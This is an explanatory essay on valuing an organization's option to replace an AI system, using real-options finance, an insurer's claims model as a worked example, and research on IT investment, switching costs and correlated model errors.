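# Real options and the value of staying able to replace an AI system

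## What does it mean to keep the option of replacing an AI system?

A real option is the ability, but not the obligation, to act later on a real asset or project, such as by delaying, expanding, repurposing or abandoning it. Economists borrowed the idea from financial markets in the 1970s to value flexibility that ordinary investment forecasts leave out. An organization that uses an AI system for important work has a real option to replace it, or a replacement option, as long as it could stop using the system and continue the work by other means. Keeping this option costs money every year, including the many years when the organization doesn't use it.

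Suppose an insurer handles its claims with a single AI system, which reads each claim, checks it against the policy and settles most cases without human help. The insurer also pays for a contract for a second model from another company and for a small team of human claims handlers who still settle some cases by hand. It hardly uses either, but they allow it to replace the incumbent system (the one now doing the work). At budget time, the finance director questions both expenses, because the incumbent costs less per claim than the team and has not failed all year. Cancelling both looks like pure saving on the director's forecast because the forecast leaves out the value of being able to replace the incumbent.

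### From shares to claims

A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price until a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. A holder who would lose money by exercising the option can let it expire, and so loses only what the option cost. Stewart Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, applied this idea to companies while trying to explain why firms borrow less than the tax rules encourage. He argued that part of a firm's value lies in real options, which are opportunities to acquire real assets on terms that may turn out to be good. The exercise price is the further investment the firm would have to make to acquire them. Later writers usually trace the term to the journal version (1977).

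*Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) matches the features of an investment project to a call option's share price, exercise price, time to expiry, riskiness and interest rate. Most of this comparison also applies to the insurer.

| | Option on a share | The insurer's replacement option |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | The price of the share | What claims handling is worth with the replacement, compared with what it is worth without one |
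| Exercise cost | The fixed price of the share | What the switch costs when the time comes: integration work, overtime, late payments, early mistakes |
| Holding cost | Nothing after the purchase | The yearly bill for the second contract, the handlers and the tests |
| Expiry | A date in the contract | No date; the option ends when the replacement would no longer work |
| Uncertainty | How much the share price moves | How likely the incumbent is to fail, misbehave, cost more or fall behind a rival |

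Holding cost is the addition to Luehrman's list. The insurer pays every year to keep its option, unlike the buyer of a share option, who pays once, so it must decide in each budget round whether to renew. Spending more on holding the option can also reduce the exercise cost, since a firm that has paid to rehearse a switch should find the real one cheaper.

An option is of little use to a holder who cannot tell when to use it. A trigger is an event that makes replacement necessary or attractive, such as a ban, an outage, a price rise, misbehavior by the system, or a better rival. Management scholars have argued over how firmly to define triggers in advance. Adner and Levinthal held that an investment is a real option only if managers can set rigid criteria beforehand for abandoning it. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004), replied that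 firms learn as they go, and that criteria written at the start reflect only what managers knew then.

That reply is fair for a research project, but there is a good case for setting at least some criteria early for an AI system, because a model can fail without stopping. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a credit-scoring model whose owner moves into a new customer segment. The model answers every application on time and every availability monitor stays green, while its scores become less and less accurate. Unless somebody has decided beforehand how much error is acceptable, and measures it, nobody will see a trigger for replacing the model.

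### Three parts that need one another

The insurer's option consists of a fallback model, people who still know how to settle claims, and a migration path. A fallback is whatever takes over when the incumbent stops, which may be another model, people or a simpler process. The migration path consists of the interfaces, tests, data exports, contracts and know-how needed to move the work to the replacement.

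Access to a second model is of little use as a replacement without a workable way to migrate to it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing the identity and monitoring services, rebuilding any fine-tuned models (those the customer had trained further for its own purposes), and training staff on the new system. An insurer that begins this work on the day its current model stops working will not be able to settle claims with the second model that week.

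Without experienced handlers, the insurer has trouble telling whether the second model settles claims correctly, and has nobody to take the hard cases during the changeover. A small team of handlers working without a second model can settle claims well but cannot get through many, and it cannot settle any unless it can get the claim files out of the old system.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists nearly the same elements: independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures. It argues that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable replacement.

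Someone must also have the authority to order the replacement. Tran imagines two hospitals. At one, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. At the other, migration would be technically easy, but no responsible body is required to consider a well-founded complaint. Neither hospital can change course, and giving the first more oversight power or making migration even easier at the second would not fix that.

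Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what the firm could do if it lost the AI. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or manual path, and irreducible if neither is possible. One of Shelby's examples, a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact center, is close to the insurer's case. That dependency is degradable, and Shelby worries less that the assistant will fail than that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact center below the size the fallback requires. The register would still list a fallback, but Shelby does not count one "that is documented but not resourced" as a control.

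### Forced and chosen replacement

A replacement is forced when the incumbent system stops working or the organization has to stop using it, and chosen when the organization leaves a working system for something better or cheaper. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, makes this distinction in its guidance on outsourcing. The chapter *Business continuity and exit plans* separates a "stressed exit", for instance after a supplier's insolvency, from a "non-stressed exit" for commercial, performance or strategic reasons. The PRA expects firms to plan for both and to define in advance the indicators that might trigger either one.

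When replacement is forced, the option works like insurance. Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on options, said in a lecture reported by MIT News that deposit insurance is a put option. If the bank fails to pay, the depositor hands the deposit to the government and receives what the bank owed. The insurer's fallback gives it similar protection against losing its current AI system, though it may not recover all its losses. As with fire insurance on a house that hasn't burned down, a few years without a forced replacement do not show that the money spent on the fallback was wasted.

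Choosing to replace an AI system is like using a right to trade up. Christopher Culp, in GlobalCapital's *Real Options*, treats the ability to switch as an option on the better of two assets. Culp's example is an airline that commits to a family of Airbus aircraft but waits until it knows more about demand to choose between the 120-seat A319 and the 150-seat A320.

When an insurer chooses to replace its AI system, the replacement has to beat the current system by more than the exercise cost, but when the insurer is forced to switch, the replacement only has to be better than having no claims handling at all. A second model that is plainly worse than the current one, or a team that can clear a quarter of the usual volume, may therefore be worthless as an upgrade but very valuable as a backup. An insurer that chooses to switch can also run both systems side by side for months, while one whose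 supplier has collapsed may have only days.

### Why an ordinary forecast gives flexibility no value

Firms commonly judge a project by its net present value (NPV), which is its expected future cash flows, discounted to today, minus its cost. They discount because money later is worth less than money now. At 10 percent a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. Many firms discount at their hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return they demand before approving a project. *Real Options at Bell Canada* (Boyer and Gravel, 2003) describes an investment that costs $1,600 million and should bring in $166 million a year forever. At 10 percent, that income is worth $1,660 million today, so the NPV is $60 million and the standard rule is to invest.

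In their example, though, the price of the product will rise or fall by half in each of the next two years. A firm that waits, and invests only if the price has risen twice, holds an opportunity worth $441 million. Boyer and Gravel note that plain NPV is good enough for a simple project if the firm can undo the investment at negligible cost, or if it must decide now or never. The finance director's proposal meets neither condition, because dismissing the handlers would be hard to undo and the insurer could just as well do it next year.

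An example with two outcomes shows where the value of switching comes from. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis considers a project that costs $104 million and in a year will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with even odds. The average is $120 million, which is worth $100 million today at a 20 percent discount rate. The net present value (NPV) is minus $4 million, so the firm should turn the project down.

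An owner who can switch the plant to another use would have a plant worth $144 million in that use in the good case and $72 million in the bad one. In the good case the owner doesn't switch, because the current use is worth $180 million. In the bad case the owner switches and has $72 million instead of $60 million. This raises the NPV from minus $4 million to plus $2.67 million, so the right to switch is worth $6.67 million.

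The calculation needs one extra step, because a project with a better worst case is less risky and the 20 percent rate no longer fits it. Trigeorgis instead gives the good and bad cases weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Those are the weights at which the original project comes out at its known value of $100 million when discounted at the riskless rate of 8 percent. Applied to the new payoffs, they give

(0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 72) / 1.08 = 106.67.

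Even odds and the old 20 percent rate would give 105, and the same decision.

For the insurer, the present use is the incumbent and the other use is the fallback. If a forecaster assumes the incumbent stays in place whatever happens, the bad case is worth $60 million because the forecast leaves out the $72 million fallback. The forecaster has therefore assumed from the start that flexibility is worth nothing. That is sometimes correct. If the present use were worth $80 million in the bad case, no owner would switch to a use worth $72 million, and the option would be worth nothing. The $6.67 million is also the most the owner should pay, in today's money, to keep the other use available.

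### How it differs from an option on a share

Trigeorgis could work out the 0.4 and 0.6 because the example assumes a "twin", a traded asset such as oil whose price moves exactly in step with the project. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, doubts that most corporate investments have one, because he sees little reason to expect a particular factory or research project to track any particular share. When Borison tried the method on a natural gas field, the closest match was a company with twelve times the reserves. The method valued the option at $19 million against an asking price of $20 million, so a slightly worse match could have reversed the decision. No share tracks the value of one insurer's claims system, so the insurer has to estimate the probabilities itself, with no market price to check them against. It cannot sell the option either. Myers pointed out that some real options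 have no value to any firm except the one that holds them.

A replacement option also decays. A share option loses value as its expiry date approaches, but its holder keeps the full right to buy the share until the last day. The insurer gradually loses the ability to replace its system as its handlers get out of practice or leave, and as the second vendor retires the version the insurer tested. Myers made the general point in 1976 that a going concern keeps its value only through continual effort, including recruiting and training. When the upkeep stops, the option lapses, even if no one decided to give it up. The monthly figures may not show the loss, because firms that hollow out their human base can maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover, according to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026).

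Switching the AI off does not bring the option back. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, argues that it does not restore the human skills the system displaced. In the theoretical model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), once people's capability falls below a threshold, cutting back on AI may achieve nothing unless the organization also does something, such as retraining, to raise it above the threshold again.

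Finally, the option's value depends on readiness, the probability that the fallback works when the organization needs it. An option with 60 percent readiness delivers, on average, at most 60 percent of the saving that a perfectly reliable one would. Many firms would struggle to justify any readiness figure. The trade body UK Finance reports that many still cannot easily show that their stressed-exit plans would keep important services within tolerable limits, often because they have not fully mapped the data flows and subcontractors involved. Tran treats a tested export or migration as better evidence than a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate.

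Readiness to switch can also drop just when it is needed. If many insurers rely on one model and its provider fails, they may all turn to the same second vendor in the same week. The PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans in 2019, and the good practices it found included proposals to act together with other insurers that use the same supplier.

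## What did research on IT investment learn from real options?

Information-systems researchers took up real options in the early 1990s because forecasts made investment in new technology look like pure cost, just as the finance director's forecast makes a cut look like pure saving. The first project on a new system seldom earns much, and the forecasts left out whatever the firm might build on the system later. Dos Santos (1991), in *Justifying Investments in New Information Technologies*, observed that managers seldom used the standard methods for such decisions and went by "gut feel".

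### Buying the right to build later

Dos Santos proposed treating the later projects as optional. *Valuation of IT Investments Using Real Options Theory* (Ullrich, 2013), a review of 35 studies that put a money value on such options, describes Dos Santos's example. A company would install an ISDN network, an early kind of digital telephone network that carried data as well as speech, throughout its business. It could build an ISDN application later if that looked worthwhile.

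Suppose the application's cost and benefits would each average $10 million. A forecast that assumes the company will build it regardless would put its net value at zero. But if the benefits are equally likely to exceed the cost by $4 million or fall short by $4 million, a company that builds only in the good case can expect to gain $2 million before discounting, and the case for the network should include that gain.

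The company knows neither the cost nor the benefit in advance, so Dos Santos priced the right as an exchange option, a right to swap one uncertain asset for another. The option's value depends on how far the cost and the benefit may diverge. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, uncertainty about them adds nothing to the option's value, however great it is. Kumar (1996) showed in *A Note on Project Risk and Option Values of Investments* that project risk can affect the value of IT options quite differently from that of share options.

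Benaroch and Kauffman (1999), in *A Case for Using Real Options Pricing Analysis to Evaluate Information Technology*, were the first to apply the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way of pricing a share option, to a real IT decision. They studied Yankee 24, which ran a shared electronic banking network in New England and was considering offering debit-card payment in shops. To enter the market, Yankee 24 would have to spend money it could not recover on network infrastructure, and nobody knew how well its markets would accept the service. It could learn more by waiting, but would earn nothing from the service in the meantime.

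Benaroch and Kauffman compared the value of entering at different dates up to a deadline and chose the date with the highest value. They set volatility, meaning how widely the expected revenues might swing, at 50 percent after interviewing the company's decision makers. Angelou and Economides (2005) report in *Flexible ICT investments analysis using real options* that the right to wait improved on the plain NPV by up to six times at the best date. In a follow-up, *Justifying Electronic Banking Network Expansion Using Real Option Pricing*, Benaroch and Kauffman (2000) concluded that traditional methods would have given Yankee 24 the wrong recommendation.

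The advice on timing was more robust than the valuation. Varying the volatility from 10 to 100 percent changed the option's value by as much as 270 percent but did not change the best date to enter, so a manager who distrusted the dollar figure could still have used the recommended date.

The third case is closer to an AI replacement, because the firm already had a working system. In *Options Analysis of Software Platform Decisions* (2000), Taudes, Feurstein and Mild studied a company deciding whether to stay on SAP R/2, a business software package, or move to its successor, R/3. Taudes had earlier described such a company as buying functions embedded in the platform, which it can use once the base system is running if they turn out to be worth it (*Software Growth Options*, 1998). For the R/3 decision, Taudes and colleagues valued five possible additions: electronic purchasing, electronic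 invoicing, sales workflow, document handling and web sales.

They split the value of the move into the NPV of the applications the company would certainly run and the option value of the five it might add. A team of planners, accountants, IT staff and consultants estimated the volatilities, which ranged from 35 to 80 percent. Angelou and Economides report that the option value was four times the conventional NPV, and that the whole plan was worth more than two and a half times its conventional NPV. These multiples are consistent if the conventional NPV was negative, since a loss of 1 plus options worth 4 is a gain of 3. In that case, a company that relied on the conventional NPV alone would have stayed on R/2.

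Each of these multiples compares two estimates, and none is based on money that a firm later made. In 2002, Benaroch doubted that managers could use such growth options in practice, because they can hardly list in advance everything a platform might lead to, let alone estimate what each addition would earn. Taudes and colleagues assumed that they had the full list and that no addition would affect the value of another.

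The result can also depend on a single guess. When Angelou and Economides recalculated a plan to expand the information system of the Cyprus telecommunications authority, a volatility of 15 percent more than doubled the NPV. At any volatility below 12 percent the project lost money, so a planner who was slightly less uncertain about the future would have had to reject it.

### Options have to be built in

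Fichman (2004), in *Real Options and IT Platform Adoption*, tried to explain why some IT platforms offer more option value than others, and so when a firm should be among the first to adopt one. The model has 12 factors, drawn from research on technology strategy, organizational learning, innovation bandwagons and technology adaptation. Roughly, a platform offers more option value if it affects work that matters to the firm's competitive position, if the firm can learn to use it, if enough others adopt it, and if the firm can adapt it to unplanned uses.

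Wide use and customization can have opposite effects on how easily a firm can replace a platform. A platform that many firms use is likely to attract rivals and consultants who make it easier to replace. Adapting a platform thoroughly to a firm's own habits makes it more useful to that firm, but probably also harder to replace.

Benaroch also argued in 2002 that managers have to build options into an IT project. They must decide which risks they want to be able to respond to, design the project so that they can, and pay for it. A power company faces the same choice when it builds a plant. McGrath and colleagues mention using options analysis to decide whether the ability to burn more than one fuel is worth its extra cost. Without equipment for a second fuel, the owner can't switch when the price of the first one rises.

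Flexibility sometimes costs more than it is worth. Angelou and Economides describe a project to merge 15 data marts, the small databases that serve single departments, into one warehouse. Splitting the work into two stages would have let managers stop halfway, an option worth about 12 percent of the project's plain NPV. With three stages, the option to stop was worth about 17 percent. But staging also delayed the savings from the merger, and that delay cost more than the option was worth, so the best plan was to do everything at once. The project was fairly predictable, with a volatility of about 10 percent. In a riskier project, the option to stop could have been worth more than the delay cost.

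A firm can also create options through modularity, which means building a system from parts that can be replaced separately. Suppose the insurer's claims system has one part that reads claims and another that checks them against the policy. In a year there will be a new version of each part, with even odds of being $1 million better or $1 million worse, independently of the other. If the two parts only work as a pair, the insurer must replace both or neither. It gains $2 million if both new versions are better, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise gains nothing by switching, so the option to replace the pair is worth $0.5 million on average.

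If the insurer can replace each part on its own, it expects to gain $0.5 million from each, or $1 million in total. Modularity is worth an extra $0.5 million, so the insurer should pay for it if the additional design work costs less than that. In 2000, Baldwin and Clark similarly asked whether modularity was worth the more complex design it required.

### Committing late to a technology that keeps improving

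*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes modularity in its analysis of the decision to adopt AI. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software and may hold investments that the subject affects.

In the model, a firm's earnings from AI in a period equal its capability (*k*) multiplied by the level of the AI it runs (*m*) and the importance of the work (*A*). Today the firm can deploy AI fully, at a cost *I* that it won't get back. It can instead run a pilot, which costs less and earns nothing directly but raises its capability. Or it can wait. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees how far AI has advanced and deploys only if doing so pays.

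A firm that deploys today doesn't get the full benefit of later progress. Its system captures only a share of it, which Tewari calls ρ. If AI improves from level 1 to level 2 and ρ is 0.2, the installed system runs at level 1.2. The rest is out of reach unless the firm pays for a new implementation. The value of deploying now is

*D* = *Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + δ*A*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + ρ(μ − *m*₀)]

where *k*₀ and *m*₀ are today's levels, *d* is what the firm learns from running the system, μ is the expected level of AI at the later date, and δ discounts later earnings. Tewari sets *A* and *m*₀ at 1, *k*₀ at 0.8, *I* at 2, *d* at 0.2 and δ at 0.95. If the firm expects AI to reach 1.8 and its system captures a fifth of the progress, deploying now is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16, or −0.098.

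The next table compares this with a future in which the firm expects faster progress.

| Choice today, with ρ at 0.2 | Value if AI should reach 1.8 | Value if AI should reach 2.4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −0.098 | 0.016 | 0.114 |
| Pilot | 0.117 | 0.726 | 0.609 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.146 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but deployment gains the least. A firm that deploys gets a fifth of the extra progress, while a firm that waits gets all of it if it later adopts. The pilot gains the most because it leaves the firm with more capability to use the better technology. Faster progress can therefore justify delay even though it makes AI more useful.

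The result depends heavily on ρ. If the system captures 80 percent of the progress and the firm expects AI to reach 1.8, deploying now is worth 0.358, more than either a pilot or waiting. Tewari derives a threshold for ρ above which a firm should deploy at once. With the paper's values, the threshold is about 66 percent when the firm expects AI to reach 1.4, 48 percent at 1.8 and 73 percent at 2.4. Some expected progress favors a modular system that can take advantage of it. But beyond some point, more expected progress strengthens the case for a pilot faster than the case for deployment.

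Tewari's examples of what raises ρ include software that isn't tied to one model, the ability to change vendors, and tests that work on any model. These are much the same as a migration path. An insurer that pays for them can replace its model when a better one appears and is better prepared if it has to give up the current one. The claims handlers' knowledge of which cases need judgment and how to recognize a wrong settlement also helps, because it is part of *k* and remains useful after the model changes.

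The model leaves out the cost of building a modular system, which a finance director would ask about first. It also reduces the quality of AI to a single number, although a new AI model may be better at reading claims and worse at explaining refusals. It treats competition only as an extra cost of delay. So we can learn little about any actual firm from the thresholds. The reasoning behind them is more useful, because a firm can apply it without the numbers by asking how much of the next AI model's improvement its present system would let it use.

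### The argument over exit rules

Tewari wants firms to decide which results would turn a pilot into a deployment and which would end it, because a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense. Adner and Levinthal had gone further in 2004 by making rigid exit rules part of the definition of a real option.

Adner and Levinthal object that a share option has an expiry date, which caps what its holder can lose, while a project has none. Somebody has to stop the project, and organizations are bad at that. Stopping is even harder when the project's aims can change. If a product fails in one market, its team can propose another, and if the technology disappoints, the team can redefine what it is for. No result then counts as failure, so the firm can keep paying indefinitely, without the limited loss that makes an option worth buying. Adner and Levinthal therefore excluded projects with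 flexible markets or technical goals from real options, and saw them as a looser kind of exploration that firms fund out of spare resources.

McGrath and colleagues found this far too narrow. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices or gives the firm preferential access to later opportunities. A project with flexible aims creates future choices almost by definition. They also objected that Adner and Levinthal had reduced flexibility to abandonment, when a firm may instead change a project's scale or use what it has built for something else.

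McGrath and colleagues described a case from McGrath's own experience. In 2001, a large organization planned to spend heavily on Bluetooth connections in public places, expecting millions of devices to use them within three years. After McGrath's involvement, the team decided to start with small markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved, and to expand only if the technology matured. The organization later closed the venture and folded the work into an existing business. McGrath and colleagues say the smaller commitment made it easier to change direction. This is one case told by a participant, and nobody can say how the original plan would have ended. But it shows a firm ending a project whose aims had changed along the way.

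The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to stop a project. McGrath and colleagues list practices that help, drawn from research on failing projects. Several are rules set in advance: minimum targets, public limits on spending and regular evaluations. It also helps to have someone other than the person who started the project judge it, to make bad results less threatening to report, and to have an alternative available. They cite a study of the baggage system at Denver's airport, where managers recognized the problem, re-examined what they were doing, looked for alternatives and then exited. Only one part of that process involved comparing the project's value with earlier expectations.

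An AI system in daily use can be as hard to stop as a failing project. The manager who chose the insurer's system may have staked their reputation on it and may also receive the error reports. A written error limit helps, but it will help more if somebody else measures the errors and the manager can report a breach without losing their job. The fallback also helps, because it is easier to admit that a system has to go when something can replace it.

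### Rights to enter and rights to leave

Nearly all of this research values a right to enter a market, expand a system, delay an investment or build in stages. Ullrich sorts 28 of the 35 studies by type of IT investment and shows which option each one values. Only one of the 28 values a right to abandon, which applies to a leased accounting package, and none values a right to switch, although Ullrich's list of option types includes switching.

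*Economics of architectural investments in industrial practice* (Ivanovic and America, 2008) comes closer to the question of replacement. It covers the phasing out of old software in a line of medical imaging products at Philips Healthcare. Ivanovic and America used real options to structure the decision but plain NPV to value it. They also noted that firms often postpone investments in software architecture because the value is hard to estimate and the long-term benefits are hard to explain. The insurer faces the same difficulty when it budgets for its claims handlers and its second contract.

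The arguments for deciding after new information arrives, for modular design and for exit rules apply to leaving a system as well as to entering a market. The large multiples from the case studies do not apply to replacing a system, because they came from specific opportunities to earn more, while much of the value of a replacement option comes from avoiding a loss that may never occur.

The other difference is upkeep. A company that runs R/3 every day needs no separate effort to preserve its option to add web sales, because its staff already use and maintain the platform. Yankee 24 could wait without paying a team to stay ready. The insurer seldom uses its fallback in ordinary work, so it has to pay separately for practice.

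In Tewari's model, too, waiting costs the firm nothing. According to a brief remark in the paper, adding a cost of staying ready would create a range of cases in which the firm does best to do nothing, but would not change the main results. For the insurer, this cost is the bill that the finance director wants to stop paying.

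## How can an option that is rarely used be priced?

The insurer's finance director wants to stop paying for the fallback. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often the insurer has to give up its AI system, how likely the fallback is to work, and how much it would save.

### Pricing a forced replacement

Suppose triggers that force a replacement arrive at an average rate of λ a year. The fallback works with probability *q*, its readiness, and when it works it cuts the insurer's loss by *D*. Upkeep costs *c* a year. On average the option saves λ*qD* a year, so it is worth keeping if

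λ*qD* > *c*

In an invented example, the insurer expects to lose its system about once in ten years, so λ is 0.1. Without preparation, the loss would cost it $12 million in late payments, overtime and emergency integration work. With a working fallback it would cost $2 million, so *D* is $10 million. Readiness is 0.8 and upkeep is $0.5 million a year. The option saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 10, or $0.8 million a year on average, which is $0.3 million more than it costs.

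The same inequality shows how wrong each guess can be before the answer changes. With the other figures fixed, the option breaks even if triggers come once in 16 years, if readiness is 0.5, or if the fallback saves $6.25 million. Smaller errors can also change the answer when combined. With a trigger every 12.5 years and readiness of 0.6, the expected saving would be $0.48 million, just under the cost.

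The outcome the finance director sees may also differ from the average. If triggers arrive at random at this rate, the insurer has a 37 percent chance of going ten years without one, in which case it would have spent $5 million on an option it never used.

To compare the option with a one-off expense, such as building the migration path in the first place, the insurer needs to know what the option is worth today. Suppose the arrangement ends at the first trigger, because the insurer then moves to the fallback and has to prepare a new one. The chance that the arrangement is still in force after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and at a discount rate of *r* a dollar due then is worth *e*^(−*rt*) today. Multiplying the yearly gain by both factors and adding it up over all future years gives

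(λ*qD* − *c*) / (*r* + λ)

At a discount rate of 8 percent, this is 0.3 / 0.18, or about $1.67 million, which is the most the insurer should pay to set up the arrangement from scratch. At 15 percent, it would be $1.2 million. The rate cannot turn this gain into a loss, because the upkeep and the expected saving fall in the same years, but it can determine whether the set-up cost looks worth paying.

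### When the fallback fails for the same reason

Readiness is probably the easiest of these numbers to overestimate. The figure of 0.8 assumes that whatever stops the incumbent does not also disable the fallback. If a share *s* of triggers disables both, readiness falls to 0.8 × (1 − *s*). If that share is one in four, readiness is 0.6 and the yearly gain falls from $0.3 million to $0.1 million, and at three in eight the gain is zero.

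Buying the fallback from another company helps with some of the events that could force a switch. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing, for each model in use, the next-highest scorer on the relevant ability from a different provider, as long as the gap between their scores is acceptable. That gap measures the performance the firm would lose by switching. The rule is sensible for an outage or a sudden change in a provider's policy, but it helps less when an insurer has to drop its current model for misreading a certain kind of claim, since the fallback may misread the same claims.

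Such overlap is common. On one leaderboard that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The strongest available substitute may therefore share many of the incumbent's mistakes.

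Changing provider may reduce the overlap in errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine provider families on a mix of standard benchmarks. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites a general rule from resilience research that redundancy protects a system only if the parts that do the same job respond differently to a disturbance. A model from a different provider won't necessarily respond differently.

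Adding more fallback models may help less than pairwise comparisons suggest. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.1 percent. The size of this gap may not carry over to insurance claims, since the estimate rests on only 17 mathematics problems. But the reason for the gap applies to claims too, because correlations between pairs cannot show how often three or more models fail together. An insurer with one fallback model can run both models on the same past claims and count the ones that both get wrong. With several fallbacks, it has to count the claims that all the models get wrong.

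### Pricing a chosen replacement

A chosen replacement needs a different calculation. Here the insurer holds an exchange option, the kind Dos Santos used for the ISDN network. The standard formula dates from 1978 and is the work of Margrabe, in *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another*. If the rival is worth *V*₁ today, the incumbent is worth *V*₂, and the right to swap them lasts *T* years, the right is worth

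*V*₁N(*d*₁) − *V*₂N(*d*₂)

where

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*₁/*V*₂) + σ²*T*/2] / (σ√*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

N(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of the two values, and ρ is now the correlation between their movements. The combined volatility σ measures how far the two values are likely to move apart.

Suppose each model is worth $20 million to the insurer, each value has a volatility of 20 percent, and the right to swap models lasts a year. If the two values move independently, the right is worth about $2.25 million. If their correlation is 0.9, it is worth about $0.71 million, because the rival's value is less likely to rise far above the current model's.

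*The Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities* (Carr, 1988) explains the reasoning behind the formula. An investor who holds the option can buy and sell the two underlying assets in proportions that cancel all the risk. The resulting portfolio costs nothing, so it must also earn nothing, or traders could make unlimited profits without risk. That condition determines the option's price without a forecast of how fast either asset will grow.

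The argument needs assumptions that no claims system meets. There must be no transaction costs, investors must be able to sell assets they don't own, and neither asset may pay out anything before the swap. The two values must also move continuously, with constant volatilities and a constant correlation. A ban violates the continuity assumption because the incumbent's value drops to zero overnight, which is one reason to price forced replacement separately.

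Margrabe proved that if neither asset makes payouts, the holder of such an option never gains by using it before it expires. Carr notes that if both assets pay a steady income, the result still holds when the asset received pays at a lower rate than the one given up. A better claims model starts saving money the day the insurer installs it, so an insurer that applied Margrabe's result literally could delay a good upgrade for no reason.

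Transaction costs matter even more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what ties customers to an AI provider even when a rival model could do the job: stored conversations, access credentials, links to other software, prompt libraries, and in-house tests tuned to one model's behavior. It argues that these costs are large using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the text there at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), although open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. This is weak evidence of high switching costs, because switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter and many of those customers may have chosen closed models for their better performance.

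A simpler example includes the switching cost and needs no formula. In a year, a rival model will prove to be worth either $4 million more or $4 million less than the incumbent, with even odds. Switching costs $1 million if the insurer has kept its migration path in order and $3.5 million if it has not. If the rival proves better, a prepared insurer gains $3 million by switching and an unprepared one gains $0.5 million. Those gains are worth $1.5 million and $0.25 million on average, so preparation is worth $1.25 million before discounting.

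The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger swing in the rival's value.

| The rival proves better or worse by | Average gain if prepared | Average gain if unprepared | Value of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.5 million | 0 | $0.5 million |
| $4 million | $1.5 million | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |
| $8 million | $3.5 million | $2.25 million | $1.25 million |

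AI's unpredictability is a common argument for not committing to one system, and the table partly supports it. When the swing is below $1 million, no one switches and preparation is worthless. As the swing grows from $1 million to $3.5 million, preparation gains value because only a prepared insurer can profit from the better model. Above $3.5 million, an unprepared insurer would switch too, so the value of preparation stops growing. It saves $2.5 million in switching costs half the time, however good the rival turns out to be.

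The example includes only one switch, so it understates the value of a migration path the insurer can reuse. Carr extended Margrabe's formula to chains of exchanges, in which each exchange brings the right to make another, and Taudes used such chains to value software platforms. But Carr's version requires the dates and terms of every exchange in advance, which nobody knows for models that don't exist yet.

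### Why the two values do not add up

Adding the $0.8 million from forced replacement to the $1.25 million from chosen replacement would count some of the same money twice. When a trigger forces the insurer to replace the system, part of the $10 million it saves comes from having a cheaper way to migrate, and it cannot save that part again by choosing to migrate in the same year.

In Margrabe's more general version of this point, an option to exchange one asset for another is both a call option on the asset received and a put option on the asset given up. The same right to switch from the incumbent to a rival can therefore be described as a chance to buy something better or as protection against the incumbent losing value.

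A safer method is to list the kinds of year the insurer might have and give each its own payoff. One year in ten brings a forced replacement, in which preparation saves $8 million on average after allowing for readiness, so it contributes $0.8 million a year. If a rival worth considering turns up in a quarter of the other nine years, voluntary replacement contributes 0.9 × 0.25 × $1.25 million, or about $0.28 million. After deducting $0.5 million for upkeep once, the option is worth about $0.58 million a year, compared with the $1.55 million that adding the two headline figures would have given.

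Even this total assumes that one fallback can serve both purposes, which a small team of handlers cannot.

### Full upkeep, reduced upkeep or none

So far the insurer has either maintained its fallback or given it up. Shipowners have long had an intermediate option. When freight rates are poor, an owner can lay a ship up, pay a small crew to maintain it, and return it to service when the market recovers. Dixit and Pindyck analyzed this choice, which they call mothballing, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their model, the price fluctuates, and the owner has separate price thresholds for building a ship, laying it up, reactivating it and scrapping it.

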